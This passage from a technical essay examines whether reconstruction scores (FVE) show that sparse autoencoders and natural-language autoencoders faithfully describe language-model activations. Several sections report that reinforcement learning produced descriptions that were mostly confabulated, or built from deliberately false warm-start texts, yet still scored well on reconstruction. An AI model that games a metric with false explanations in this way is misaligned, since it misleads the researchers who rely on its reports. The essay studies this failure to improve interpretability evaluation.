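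Training on only 10 million tokens is a more serious problem. Longer training reversed the order of the two models at k = 32. At k = 8, training the 70M model's SAE on 50 million tokens halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%, while FVE increased only from 0.807 to 0.863. These experiments therefore don't show that larger models are harder to reconstruct faithfully, though they do show that a reconstruction with an FVE of 0.96 can badly damage a model's predictions.

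Prediction loss can also miss some damage. If splicing in a reconstruction swaps the probabilities of two incorrect tokens but leaves the correct token's probability unchanged, the loss stays the same, whereas KL divergence detects the change.

### Has the SAE found the right features?

An SAE can explain most of the variance without learning most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100-dimensional artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

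When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of different sizes) recovered only 7–9%.

The frequencies explain much of this. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^(−5.5) to 10^(−1.2). The most common fraction q of the features then accounts for about

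1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all feature occurrences, and roughly the same share of the variance. For q = 0.09, that is 59%. An SAE that learns only the commonest 9% of features can already explain most of the variance, and it can cover part of the rest with directions that match no true feature.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered even fewer features when every feature was equally common. In that test, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in its dictionary. TopK improved, recovering 99.9% of them. With 20 adjustable values for a 100-dimensional activation, many wrong dictionaries can evidently explain most of the variance.

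No list of true features exists for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions stayed partly or wholly random. A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training. A frozen encoder does the same for the directions that determine when each feature responds. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

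| SAE | FVE | Concept detection | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where chance is 0.5. Targeted editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs also scored almost the same, close to 0.9, on an automated test of whether their features are interpretable.

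The soft-frozen result is less damning than it first appears, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues reply that an exact match with any given feature is still extremely unlikely, and that tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681.

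FVE was also the best measure for distinguishing trained SAEs from the restricted ones. The trained SAE scored significantly higher on FVE in all 30 comparisons across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, but in 21 on concept detection and 20 on editing. The results therefore count against the other tests at least as much as against FVE. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised models also score well, which is a separate reason for caution.

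Reconstruction can also stop improving long before the features stabilize. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs for a small model trained on modular arithmetic reached their final reconstruction loss by epoch 20, but the dictionaries from different seeds kept growing more similar for over 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar gap when training compute is limited. A stopping rule based on FVU is suitable for comparing reconstruction, but it may end training before the dictionary is worth interpreting.

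### Can a false description score well?

NLA descriptions can be mostly false and still produce a good FVE. Researchers showed this in 2026 by training NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B with different warm-start texts. The control used ordinary summaries and reached an FVE of 0.70.

For another NLA, the warm start taught the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage and nothing else. When the reconstructor received the exact quotation, its FVE was 0.81. But the verbaliser couldn't recover the quotation from the activation, so the complete NLA began reinforcement learning at an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the control. It finished at 0.67, almost level with the control.

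The NLA's finished descriptions were mostly invented passages, not accurate quotations. For example, one source text was about a web company warning a television network that another developer was cheating it. The NLA produced a passage about someone struggling to find a reliable web developer, which had the right subject and last word but the wrong details. This was a quick experiment, run once, and the researcher had little confidence in the exact figures.

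In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false statements for the warm start. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, although a later Claude model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the control. Reinforcement learning had also lowered the control's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%, while its FVE rose.

This is probably because most of the score comes from a small part of the description. Even the deliberately false texts usually named the last token correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67. False details can also carry information if they vary consistently with the source text, because the reconstructor can learn the pattern.

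*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports a similar result on Qwen 3.6 27B. Reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but about 90% of the specific claims in the descriptions had no support in the input. Language-model judges preferred the later descriptions only 54.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the reconstruction test. A description has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the second with a false claim of similar wording would hardly change the score.

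An intervention can test the second kind of claim. In earlier research that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap probably wouldn't have had this effect if the first feature hadn't represented Texas in the model's reasoning.

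One objection is that reconstruction seems to favour true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from NLA descriptions, deleting true ones hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that reconstruction favours claims close to the passage, which would also explain why deleting related false claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. They add that the rate of false claims didn't fall during training. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the test can't show whether claims about the model's reasoning are true.

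Their argument is strongest for claims about goals, beliefs and decisions. For a claim about content, such as "this activation represents a rabbit", identifying the activation is most of what the reader wants. But the Qwen experiments show that a reader can't rely on FVE even for claims about content, since most claims about the text were wrong.

### What the score can still show

A high score does limit how much the code can have missed. Suppose an autoencoder leaves a fraction u of the total variance unexplained, and one direction holds a fraction s of that variance. The error along this direction can't exceed the total error, so

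unexplained fraction along the direction ≤ u/s

An NLA with an FVE of 0.75 must recover at least half the variance along a direction that holds 50% of the total, but it could completely miss a direction that holds 5%. With an FVE of 0.99, it would have to recover at least 80% of the variance along that smaller direction. These limits apply whether or not a person could read the information. The reconstructor receives only the description, so any information it gets about a particular activation must be in the text, even if the text is false when read as ordinary English.

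FVE therefore remains useful for comparing training runs on one subject model, at the same layer, with the same recipe and test text. Researchers can also use it to compare how well different models' activations can be reconstructed after the same kind of compression, provided they match the code size and account for massive activations and the mean. That comparison doesn't require the SAE's features to be ones the model itself uses.

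The frozen decoders from Korznikov and colleagues could make comparisons between models more informative. With about 160 active features, fully trained BatchTopK SAEs had an FVE of 0.852 on the middle of Gemma 2 2B and 0.805 on the middle of Llama 3 8B. With the decoder frozen at random directions, the scores were 0.570 and 0.426. Llama was harder to reconstruct even with random directions, probably in part because 160 features cover a smaller share of its 4,096 dimensions. Learning the directions reduced the gap from 0.144 to 0.047, so Llama's lower final score doesn't mean that its SAE learned less.
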